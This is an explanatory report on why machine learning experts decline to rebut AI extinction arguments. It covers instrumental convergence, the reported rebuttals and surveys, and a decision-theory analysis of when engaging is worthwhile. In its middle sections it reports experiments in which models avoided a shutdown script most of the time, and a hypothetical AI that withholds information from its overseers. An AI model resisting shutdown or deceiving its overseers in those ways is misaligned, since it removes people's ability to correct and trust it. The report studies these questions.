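# Why machine learning experts decline to answer AI extinction arguments

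## What are experts asked to answer, and what counts as declining?

An extinction argument is an argument that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill all humans, usually by pursuing goals that people did not intend and cannot correct. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea into a book-length argument in *Superintelligence*. In this report, machine learning experts are people who publish or work professionally on machine learning or a close field such as computational linguistics. Some leading experts now support extinction arguments, and many others doubt them. Most of the doubters have never written a detailed reply, and some have explained why they would rather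 not.

The best-known public expression of the worry is the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, released by the non-profit Center for AI Safety in May 2023. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

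Signing such a sentence commits a person to very little about how extinction would happen. The Center says it wrote the sentence to help people voice a worry they found hard to raise, and to let experts see how many others shared it. Someone who disagrees can say so, but because the sentence has no premises, a proper answer has to address the arguments behind it.

### The argument, step by step

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, sort those arguments into two families. In one, the danger comes from accidents or from people who misuse AI, for instance to design a pathogen. In the other, which they call the more prominent in the literature, the AI system itself pursues goals that clash with human survival. In slightly plainer words, their outline of it runs:

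1. It is hard to state precisely what we want an AI system to do, and an imprecise instruction can have perverse results.
2. Whatever its final goal, a system is likely to seek certain means to it: staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping its goal unchanged.
3. Capability may rise fast, because a system that can improve itself also gets better at improving itself.
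4. When people see that the system is not doing what they meant, they will try to shut it down or change its goal, and it is likely to resist.
5. If it is by then far more capable than people at planning, persuasion and much else, it can foresee and block their attempts, and they cannot regain control.

Conclusion: a system whose goals clash with human survival could kill everyone.

Step 1 describes the problem King Midas had when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend, so step 1 amounts to a claim that alignment is hard. Philosophers call step 2 instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. This requires no malice. Even a system built for a dull task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because being off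 would make it fail at the task.

The steps depend on one another. Resistance to correction follows only if most systems would protect themselves, and permanent loss of control follows only if the systems are already more capable than we are. Several steps are also qualified with "may" or "likely", so the conclusion is that there is a risk of unstated size.

Other writers divide the argument differently. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it with two premises, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses six. An expert answering "the argument" therefore has to pick a version first, and defenders may reply that it was the wrong one. The literature review in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites several authors who complain that critics misread the case as a single chain of premises,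 when it consists of many separate routes to catastrophe. If they are right, refuting one premise rules out only one route.

### What a detailed rebuttal looks like

A detailed rebuttal identifies the premises of a specific extinction argument and explains which fail and why. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists the six premises of Carlsmith's version and finds that the leading arguments for two of them appeal to instrumental convergence. He then distinguishes three claims that are often made together: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will actually seek power, and that they will seek it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The second claim is stronger than the first, and the third is much stronger still. The extinction argument depends on the third, but many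 statements of instrumental convergence give only the first. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

Proponents defend the argument by pointing to AI systems that learned the wrong goal in training, such as an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but instead collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts the examples but answers that many involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the degree of error the argument requires, which is a system that would accept humanity's disempowerment to achieve its goal.

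Thorstad also responds to a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. For most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, the agent does at least as well by keeping more options open. Shutdown is a state with no exits, so most shufflings favour avoiding it. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most shufflings favour entering it. Perhaps engineers could then neutralise a dangerous system by giving it a Dreamland. Or perhaps a capable system would treat all those states as much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour, and the original result gives little reason to expect it to avoid shutdown.

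Some of Thorstad's arguments are stronger than others. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give every living human a tumour to speed up cancer research, and it answered that it would not. He uses this to show that modern systems understand instructions better than the argument assumes. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a more capable model would do if it had the means. But a defender who raises this objection is now disputing a specific inference behind a specific premise, and a third party can follow the dispute. Thorstad concludes only that the leading defences do not establish the strong claim, not that the claim is false.

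A companion paper, Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), applies the same method to step 4, resistance to correction, where there is experimental evidence to dispute. It discusses a test in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that their next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, both OpenAI models, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Thorstad objects that the task involved no significant harm, that this was one study of one task, and that the problem persisted largely in one model. He adds that a Google DeepMind team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by spelling out how to comply. These objections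 fairly limit what the experiment can support, but they leave open how later, more capable systems would behave when more is at stake.

### Four kinds of response

Most responses to extinction arguments are nothing like Thorstad's. Silence is the hardest to illustrate because there is nothing to quote. The closest example on record comes from the Center for AI Safety, which noted in its press release that leaders from Meta had not signed its statement. This is a weak example, because people withhold signatures for many reasons and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, later told journalists that he was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI's capabilities.

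An example of a short dismissal comes from Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, in an April 2024 interview with *El País*. Swoboda and colleagues quote her as calling the claim that AI could destroy humanity "to say the least, very unlikely and speculative". She added that she did not believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. This rejects a premise of the extinction argument, but she gives no reasons in the quoted passage, and an interview leaves little room for them.

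Ridicule in the scholarly record is mostly gentle. When the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, collected reactions to the May 2023 statement, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey blamed AI's risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". His joke is about the believers and does not address their premises.

Machine learning experts have also written longer replies. In July 2023, Blake Richards and three co-authors published one in the magazine *Noema*. They argued that a superintelligent system would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, so it would have a reason to preserve humanity, at least until the whole economy ran without human labour, and that people would have many chances to reconsider before then. This is a detailed rebuttal of step 5, the permanent loss of control. Swoboda and colleagues answer that Richards and his co-authors underestimate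 what a superintelligence could do, since it might trade on financial markets, manipulate people or break into infrastructure without anyone's permission. The disagreement is specifically about how much a very capable system would need our cooperation.

These labels apply to individual responses, because the same person can give a curt interview one month and write a careful essay the next. Declining means knowing of the arguments and choosing not to give a detailed rebuttal, whether by silence, a short dismissal or ridicule. A speech recognition specialist who has never come across instrumental convergence has not declined, even though outsiders can't distinguish that person from a colleague who read Bostrom's book, thought it foolish and chose not to respond.

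### Reasons about truth and reasons about cost

Suppose a stranger sends a town's engineer a forty-page letter claiming that the bridge is about to fall. The engineer might put it aside because the bridge passed a load test in the spring, which is a reason about truth because it bears on whether the letter is correct. Or she might put it aside because she has no time for forty pages this month, or because a public reply would frighten people who need to cross. These practical reasons can be good ones for not answering, but they have no bearing on whether the bridge is safe.

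Experts often address two questions together: whether the danger is real, and whether talking about it draws attention away from other problems. Mitchell's "very unlikely" addresses the first. In the same answer, she said that a focus on existential threats takes attention from things that are important now. Swoboda and colleagues examine that second claim separately and find it largely unsupported. Talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects, or leave them unharmed, whether or not the danger is real.

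### How scarce are scholarly rebuttals?

Swoboda and colleagues report that critics of extinction arguments get plenty of room in newspapers, blogs and social media, but in January 2025 they could find "hardly any" scholarly work that developed the critics' position rigorously. (One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the team has some connection to the dispute.) An earlier survey, *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), does not fill the gap. It catalogues the sceptics' objections but sorts them "by the type of mistaken thinking involved", which presumes that they are wrong.

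Swoboda and colleagues name one exception, a paper by Müller and Cannon, who think that the word "intelligence" changes meaning between the argument's two premises. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, where "intelligence" means general intelligence like ours, but greater. The other is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, where it means only skill at reaching a given goal. If the word has two meanings, the premises can't be combined to support the conclusion. If it has only one, they argue, one of the premises is false, because a generally intelligent agent could reflect on a bizarre goal and revise it, as people sometimes do. A defender can answer that an agent able to revise its goal might not revise it in our favour. Müller and Cannon anticipate such replies and point out that humans do change their goals on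 reflection, which is evidence about humans but less clearly about machines.

The claim of scarcity was already somewhat too strong when the preprint appeared. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, had argued in a peer-reviewed journal that step 3, the rapid rise in capability, rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Later that year Sharadin (2024) concluded that "we needn't be scared", at least not because of instrumental convergence. Swoboda and colleagues still kept the claim in the abstract of their journal version, published in November 2025.

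Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, dispute the claim in step 2 that a rational system would protect its present goal. They point out that dropping a goal doesn't mean failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the same step with decision theory and gets mixed results. He finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires have some bias towards preserving them, in line with Bostrom's conjecture, but Thorstad reads the work as showing that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking without more substantial assumptions about the agent.

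In December 2025 the journal *Philosophy of AI* ran an exchange on a target article, *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a two-premise argument that AI threatens humanity. The journal had called for replies. In one of them, *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that Cappelen and colleagues never substantiate the claim that extremely powerful systems would come into destructive conflict with people. Cappelen and colleagues (2025) then answered each critic in detail. Thorstad's two papers on power-seeking and shutdown followed in 2026.

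Not all of the new work meets that standard. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, a manuscript then under review, El Louadi (2025) disputes every step of the argument, on the basis that nobody has observed self-sustaining improvement or lethal misalignment. The manuscript's evidence stops in November 2025, and a case based on what has not happened yet must be constantly updated. One of its main pieces of evidence is that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But scores cannot exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models neared the maximum, regardless of how their abilities were changing.

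Few rebuttals have been published so far. About ten are described above, one of them unrefereed and one a magazine essay. By comparison, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil drew on 81 peer-reviewed papers for a review of the assumptions behind AI existential risk. Nearly all the rebuttals in journals are by philosophers and appeared in philosophy journals. The *Noema* essay is the only rebuttal described above by machine learning researchers.

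## Which reasons do experts give, and how do we know?

Experts who decline to answer extinction arguments tend to give one or more of seven reasons. The table gives an example of each reason and shows whether it concerns the truth of the argument or the drawbacks of answering it. The examples come from the Scientific American article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*; the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of sceptics' objections; the 2023 extension of that survey by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy; and *Interviews*, a website about the Stanford researcher Vael Gates's 97 conversations with AI researchers.

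| Reason | Speaker and date | What they said, in a clause | Bears on | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too speculative | Michael Littman, 2015 | the setting for safety work is "still absurdly speculative" | truth and cost | Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy |
| Too far off | Devdatt Dubhashi and Shalom Lappin, 2017 | runaway machine intelligence is very improbable in the foreseeable future | truth | Yampolskiy |
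| Answering lends credibility | Thomas Dietterich, early 2024 | asking about extinction this way promotes the idea | cost | Scientific American |
| Distraction | Tim van Erven, early 2024 | vague talk of extinction hides more urgent problems | cost | Scientific American |
| Entry cost | anonymous interviewees, 2022 | they would need to learn more first | cost | *Interviews* |
| Outside my field | anonymous interviewees, 2022 | their skills and priorities lie elsewhere | cost | *Interviews* |
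| No time | Margaret Mitchell, early 2024 | she ignores strangers' emails that ask for more work | cost | Scientific American |

None of these people was explaining why they had not written a detailed rebuttal. Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face (not the Melanie Mitchell quoted earlier), were explaining why they skipped a survey. Van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, filled in the same survey and regretted it. The anonymous interviewees were explaining why they did not work on AI alignment. Dubhashi and Lappin had argued their case in a computing magazine. The same considerations probably also keep people from writing rebuttals, since a rebuttal takes much longer than a survey, but this is an inference.

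Littman's reason has two marks because he made two points. He thought nobody understood general machine intelligence well enough to say what the danger would be, which is a reason to doubt confident claims about it. He also thought this made designing specific safeguards futile, like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The second point is about how to spend one's time, and he was happy for people to raise awareness and explore possibilities in the meantime.

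### What 97 researchers said when asked

Gates's interviews are the best evidence of what ordinary machine learning researchers, rather than the few who speak in public, think of the arguments. But Gates held them in February and March 2022, about nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the interview script used GPT-3 as its example of an impressive current system. Opinion has changed since then. In AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers, the combined forecast for when there would be a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

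According to *Interviews*, Gates drew 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, two of the largest in machine learning. The other five came from outside recommendations. Gates described these five as generally more senior people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful, and included all of them among the eleven conversations published in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022). The full group was young, with an average age of about 31, estimated from graduation dates, and included 38 doctoral students and only 3 full professors.

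The questions used a story about an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects, all of which is hard to specify precisely. Gates then asked what the researcher thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Next in the story, the executive notices that its plans fail when people shut it down, so it gives its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out some of the information. The claim for this part was that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off or limited, and that this is dangerous.

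Gates asked researchers about two claims, that alignment is hard and that a capable system would resist correction. Neither question used the word "extinction", and the standard questions did not cover a rapid rise in capability or a permanent loss of control. A researcher could accept both claims and still think the extinction argument fails.

Opinion was split on both arguments. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the alignment argument valid, while 40 never did and 2 gave no usable answer. For the shutdown argument, 55 called it valid, 36 did not, and 6 gave no answer. These figures somewhat overstate support for the arguments, because they count anyone who ever said "valid" as accepting. At some point 58 people also called the alignment argument invalid, so at least 18 gave both answers. This wavering isn't surprising, since people may have first heard the argument only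 minutes earlier.

Those who objected to the alignment argument commonly said one of the following:

- researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI;
- humans have alignment problems too, which puts some limit on how bad this one could be;
- people will test systems and add safeguards before releasing them;
- designers will not write an objective that causes the trouble;
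- alignment does not need to be perfect.

The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would not build such an incentive into the system's objective and that people or other AI systems would be watching. In a less structured part of the discussion, 17 people said that misuse of AI worried them more than misalignment, 11 said that other large-scale risks were more dangerous, and 7 said that they would need to know what type of general AI was meant before they could discuss its safety.

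Nearly all of these reasons concern whether the argument is true, or at least how large the danger is. They are short and untested, but each identifies a possible error in the argument. For instance, "People will test it first" is the start of a rebuttal, to which a defender could reply that a system capable of deceiving its overseers might behave well during the test.

Few said general AI was impossible. Of the 97 experts, 73 said at some point that it would arrive. Of those 73, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% gave a very wide range (some people gave more than one answer). Those who thought it would never arrive mostly said they couldn't see how current progress would lead to it. They were also less likely to accept the alignment argument, which makes sense if they thought the dangerous system would never exist.

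Many of the interviewees had never encountered the arguments, so they could not have declined to answer them. About three-quarters had heard of "AI safety", a term that also covers ordinary reliability and fairness, but only 41% had heard of "AI alignment". People can know the term without knowing the arguments, or the reverse, but these figures still suggest that much of the field's silence in early 2022 was due to unfamiliarity. Thirty people who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument for it once Gates explained it.

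Gates also asked 55 of the researchers, in varying words, whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Others said it was not their problem, that they were not at the forefront of such research, or that they wanted to see examples of the risk in current systems. The table's entries for entry cost and "outside my field" come from these answers.

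At the end of July 2022, Gates's team emailed 86 of the participants, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. People who had not accepted the alignment argument were somewhat more likely to say this. The team did not ask which way their beliefs had moved, so a researcher who came away more confident that the worry was silly could also have answered yes. Twelve (15%) said the interview had led them to do something new in their work, but none of them were among the thirteen who had expressed an interest in alignment.

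The analysis has weaknesses that its authors admit. One person did most of the tagging, nobody checked the tags comprehensively, and Gates chose questions during each conversation. The rough split between acceptance and rejection would probably hold with better tagging, but small differences between groups might not.

### A list compiled by an opponent

For his 2021 survey, Yampolskiy collected objections to AI risk arguments from papers, blogs, talks and magazine articles, without interviewing anyone. He sorted the 35 objections into six categories: priorities, technical issues, AI safety research, ethics, bias and miscellaneous. The technical category is the largest, with 13, such as "We can always just turn it off" and "AI can be just a tool". Most of these are reasons to think the arguments are false. The five priorities objections, which include "Too far" and the view that the problems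 of today's AI should come first, are largely about whether the risk deserves time and attention now.

Yampolskiy is a committed proponent of the view that AI could destroy humanity. He discloses in his acknowledgements that he would benefit from the growth of AI safety research, and he writes that a sharp mind would find it difficult to study the best literature and remain unconvinced. His view affects how he classifies objections. Under biased objections he lists "Keep it quiet", the worry that public discussion of AI risk might lead to regulation or a loss of funding for the field. His 35 objections include neither lack of time nor the effort of learning the subject. Instead, he calls one type of sceptic "Ignorant of literature", and although he concedes that nobody can now read everything on the subject, he sees no excuse for not knowing the main books and surveys. An interviewee who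 told Gates that she would need to learn more first would probably have called her unfamiliarity with the literature a practical obstacle.

The 2023 extension adds many quotations, under headings such as "Crux of Time Illusion". Both surveys are useful as an index of what people have said. They contain no counts, so they can't show which objections are common. Also, an opponent's one-line summary of an objection may not be the version a sceptic would defend.

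Yampolskiy also declines to answer some arguments. He calls a group of sceptical arguments "so weak they are not worth describing" and leaves them to other writers. He thinks the quality of a further list of remarks by AI researchers makes refuting them unnecessary. A sceptic might give much the same reason for ignoring Bostrom's book.

### Where the arguments part ways

In *Why They Disagree* (first posted in December 2025, revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong study what people say when they have hours to explain themselves. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview show, and used language models to break guests' statements about AI's risks and effects into conclusions and their premises. A premise can be a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. When a guest left a necessary premise unsaid, the models filled it in. Two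 human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains and had no reservations about 196.

The team then paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and looked for premises that could not both be true. They counted a disagreement as a root if it did not depend on any of the others. Causal claims made up about 40% of the roots and forecasts about 26%. Current facts made up 19% and values 11%, both lower than their shares of the premises.

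One pair is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent sceptic, and Yampolskiy. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capability to rise gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks that many well-behaved AI systems could contain the damage from a bad one. Yampolskiy thinks that a self-modifying system can never be guaranteed safe and that humanity would get no second chance. Evidence that would bear on their disagreement is easy to imagine, though some of it might arrive too late to be useful.

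The sceptical podcast guests give much the same reasons as Gates's interviewees. Ten guests argued that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Six of the optimistic chains relied on the idea that AI lacks the drives that would motivate serious harm, because people design it, whereas human drives evolved. This resembles the interviewees' objection that designers would not write a dangerous objective. The two sources used different methods on different people, so their agreement is some evidence that these reasons for doubt are common.

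The interviews are much weaker evidence about why people decline. A guest who has agreed to a long interview has already decided that the subject is worth some time, and the host is asking what they think of AI, so guests have little occasion to say that answering the arguments would take too much time. Koçak and colleagues also say that they analyse only the reasoning people express, which may differ from the private reasoning behind their opinions, and that they do not judge whether the reasoning is sound.

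### The people who do not reply

All of this evidence probably underrepresents experts who think extinction arguments are not worth their time, because they are also unlikely to take the time to tell a researcher why.

Interviews can undercount experts who think the arguments don't deserve a reply, if those experts are less likely to agree to be interviewed. Suppose 1,000 experts know the arguments and 800 of them are dismissive in this way. If 2% of those 800 agree to an interview and 10% of the other 200 do, the interviewer meets 16 dismissive experts and 20 others, so the dismissive share falls from 80% to 44%. These numbers are invented, but the overall response rate of 3.6% is realistic. Gates recalled that the rate for the conference sample was "usually <5%", which would mean more than 1,800 invitations for 92 interviews. Gates said this skewed the sample toward friendly, sociable people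 who had time, wanted to help or wanted the money.

Gates's invitation asked about the benefits and risks of AI but did not mention AI safety, so most people who ignored it were probably not refusing to discuss extinction in particular. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers of its much larger survey also obscured the topic in the invitation, and about 15% of those invited in 2023 responded.

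Margaret Mitchell is the sort of person either design would miss. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to emails from people she doesn't know "asking me to do more work". She suspected that this skews such surveys toward junior people, who get less email, and toward people who are keen to be heard. Gates's sample, which included 38 doctoral students, is consistent with that, although students also write a large share of conference papers. Her reason is purely about effort, since it would apply equally to a survey about compilers.

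Dietterich declined after reading the questions. He objected that many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in the danger, and that some told respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. He thought almost any answer to such questions could support an alarming conclusion. Hiding the topic in the invitation does not prevent this kind of refusal, which removes from the sample the people who most dislike the framing. Katja Grace, who co-led the survey, replied that it was important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned, and that the question deserved at least one survey.

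Gates's interviews have a similar gap. The doubters' reasons for not working on alignment matter most here, but Gates tended not to ask researchers about working on it if they had already rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Answers are missing for 68% of those who never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 33% of those who did.

Interview samples can easily mislead. In an exchange under the first *Transcripts*, a reader took the eleven conversations as evidence that many AI researchers know the risk arguments well. Gates replied that the five hand-picked researchers had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", and that most people in the larger sample had neither heard of it nor thought much about the world more than 50 years ahead. A few people who are willing to keep discussing the subject can also supply much of the record on sceptics. Littman, for example, agreed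 to be named in the transcript Gates published, and had already given interviews on AI risk in 2015 and 2017.

### Volunteered and elicited reasons

Experts who give their reasons in public choose both the reason and the audience. When Andrew Ng, Emily Bender or Timnit Gebru argues that extinction is the wrong thing to worry about, the statement is considered and the speaker can be held to it, but it is also meant to persuade. Few people would volunteer to a journalist that they have not read the literature, which may be why the table's entries for entry cost and "outside my field" have no names attached.

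Anonymous interviews make such admissions easier, but the interviewer chooses the subject and many of the answers are improvised. Gates noted that the conference sample's arguments were generally less carefully thought through than those of the hand-picked researchers. Gates also hoped to change minds, and thought people were more open to discussion with someone friendly, well informed and recognisably from their own research world. Some interviewees may have been more agreeable to Gates than they would have been to a hostile colleague.

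Public statements and interviews differ most clearly on whether talk of extinction distracts from near-term issues. This is one of the most common complaints that experts make in public, yet in the 28 interviews that touched on policy, only 4 people said that work should go to near-term issues. Perhaps researchers use the complaint mainly in public argument. Or perhaps extinction was getting too little attention in early 2022 for anyone to think it was crowding out other subjects, and the complaint spread after the open letters and headlines of 2023. The interviews took place too early to show which explanation is right.

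## When is it reasonable to leave an argument unanswered?

Nobody replies to every argument they disagree with, so declining isn't a fault in itself. Most of the reasons in the table above are about the drawbacks of engaging, and whether those justify declining depends on what a person gives up by not examining the argument. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard result about this from I. J. Good, the mathematician who also described the intelligence explosion.

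### Good's theorem

In 1967 Good published a three-page note proving that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the note to a puzzle set by the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given its jockey's name, and another given the jockey's name and much else besides. Ayer asked why we should prefer the second figure if each can be correct for the evidence it uses. Good answered that people who act on more evidence can expect to do at least as well as those who act on less. Frank Ramsey and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had reached similar results decades earlier.

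Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* illustrates the theorem with a bet that pays $1 if a horse called Red Rum wins and loses $1 if he doesn't. To add some numbers, suppose you think Red Rum has a 40% chance of winning. The bet loses 20 cents on average, so you would turn it down. Then a tipster offers you a free forecast. You think he is equally likely to predict a win or a loss, and that Red Rum's chance is 60% if he predicts a win and 20% if he predicts a loss. You would bet only if he predicts a win, and you would then gain 20 cents on average. Since you expect him to predict a win half the time, hearing the forecast is worth 10 cents to you.

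If the tipster were so unreliable that his forecast only moved the chance to 45% or 35%, you would never bet, and the tip would be worth nothing. It couldn't be worth less than nothing, because you could always ignore it.

The general proof works the same way. Let e stand for each thing you might find out, P(e) for its probability, and U(a, e) for the expected utility of option a if e is what you find. The two policies are then worth:

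- deciding now: the largest value, over all options a, of Σ P(e) × U(a, e)
- looking first: Σ P(e) × (the largest value, over all options a, of U(a, e))

Someone who looks at the evidence before deciding can pick the best option for each possible finding, while someone who decides now has to pick one option for all of them. Looking first therefore gives an expected result at least as good whatever she finds. She gains nothing on average only if no finding would change her choice. Any particular finding may still mislead her.

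The proof relies on several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow spell out:

- looking is free, counting money, time and lost opportunities as costs;
- looking does not affect anything that the success of the options depends on;
- the person chooses whichever option has the highest expected utility;
- she revises her beliefs by the standard rule of probability, and knows in advance that she will.

*The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to people who never learn anything for certain, so objecting that the evidence would be inconclusive isn't enough. If looking at an extinction argument might change what a researcher does, she can justify not looking only if looking has a drawback or one of the result's assumptions fails.

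The assumptions can fail. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which you can read only to within one position either way. If the hand is at 53, you learn only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so you now think the number is probably even, when it is odd. The same thing happens at every position. Suppose someone offers you bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and paying $1. You would refuse both without looking, but if you look, you will always buy the losing one. The example works only if you can't tell exactly what you have learned, because otherwise you could work out where the hand was. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like that.

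A researcher might similarly say that clever people wrote the extinction arguments, and that she would find them convincing whether or not they were sound. This would be a good reason not to read them only if she couldn't correct for it. If she knows she is easily persuaded, she can discount what she reads, and reading does no harm. It would also be odd for an expert to say this about a subject close to her own, and the same reasoning would apply equally to articles by sceptics.

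The theorem assumes that examining an argument takes no time or effort, which in practice fails more often than its other assumptions. The theorem is also about reading an argument, which an expert can do in private. Publishing a reply has side effects, and some experts decline because of them.

### What a look is worth

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a speech recognition researcher has never studied the extinction arguments. Studying them properly would take her 40 hours and have a 2% chance of changing what she does, for instance by leading her to work on alignment. If the change would be worth 1,000 hours of her present work, the expected gain is 2% of 1,000, or 20 hours. That is less than the 40 hours studying takes, so she should decline. If the change would be worth 5,000 hours, the expected gain is 100 hours and she should study the arguments.

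The two sides balance at 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. So two sensible people could agree about how likely study is to change their plans and still choose differently, because they disagree about how much the change would matter. (What the reading really costs an outsider is an empirical question.)

Unfortunately, she can't easily tell whether 1,000 or 5,000 is closer, because that depends on how serious the danger is and how much one more person could do about it, which are partly what she would be studying to find out. One researcher changing jobs would reduce the danger only slightly, if at all. Someone who already accepts the extinction argument will still say that both figures are far too low, since everyone's life is at stake. But if huge stakes were enough to settle the matter, anyone could claim her time by describing a big enough disaster.

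She could also start with a two-hour overview before committing to all 40 hours. Suppose that, nine times out of ten, the overview would show that the rest of the reading had no chance of changing her plans, and the other time it would raise the chance to 20%. The overall chance is still 2%. But in that one case in ten, even at the lower value of 1,000 hours, she should continue, because the expected gain would be 200 hours for another 38 hours of reading. Averaged over all ten cases, she gains about 14 hours after subtracting the time spent reading. So if the overview is good enough to tell her whether to go on, it can be worthwhile even when full study isn't, and lack of time is a much better excuse for skipping the full 40 hours than for skipping the first two.

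### Why a good rebuttal might never get written

Suppose she does study the arguments and finds a serious flaw. Writing a detailed rebuttal would take her another 150 hours, and would save 1,000 colleagues an hour each, because they could read her reply instead of working through the arguments themselves. The field would save far more time than she spent, but she would save none, since she already knows about the flaw. Unless she gets something else out of it, such as a publication or the fun of arguing, she is better off working on speech recognition.

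A published rebuttal is what economists call a public good, because people can benefit from it without paying for it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Individuals tend to supply too little of such goods. If twenty researchers have noticed the same flaw in an argument, each can reasonably hope that someone else will write it up.

The numbers somewhat overstate how much time a rebuttal saves. Colleagues who were going to ignore the extinction arguments anyway save none, and those who don't trust the rebuttal's author may want to check the work. But even if the saving were half as large, the person writing the rebuttal would still be spending time to save other people's.

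The field's silence is hard to interpret. There would be few rebuttals if the arguments were hard to refute, but also if they were easy to refute and nobody had a reason to spend a month doing it. An individual researcher may have a good excuse for not replying, but the profession doesn't necessarily have one, since a journal can ask for replies, as *Philosophy of AI* did, and a funder can pay for people's time.

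### How far does study move people?

The invented researcher's 2% is a guess about persuasion, but there is some evidence on how much people change their minds when they study these arguments at length. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid people by the hour to read about AI risk and discuss it with people who disagreed with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which each side has to state the other's view fairly and look for evidence that would change its own mind.

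Half of the 22 participants were sceptics, who had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters (skilled generalist forecasters) and two were domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI. The organisers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project.

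These categories don't show how many of the 22 were machine learning researchers. In the earlier tournament, "domain experts" included well-published AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and existential risk researchers at think tanks. Unless some of the superforecasters also worked in machine learning, the study included at most two sceptical machine learning experts.

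The project lasted eight weeks. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median hours spent | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 31 | 25% | 20% |

Even these small changes were not all due to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

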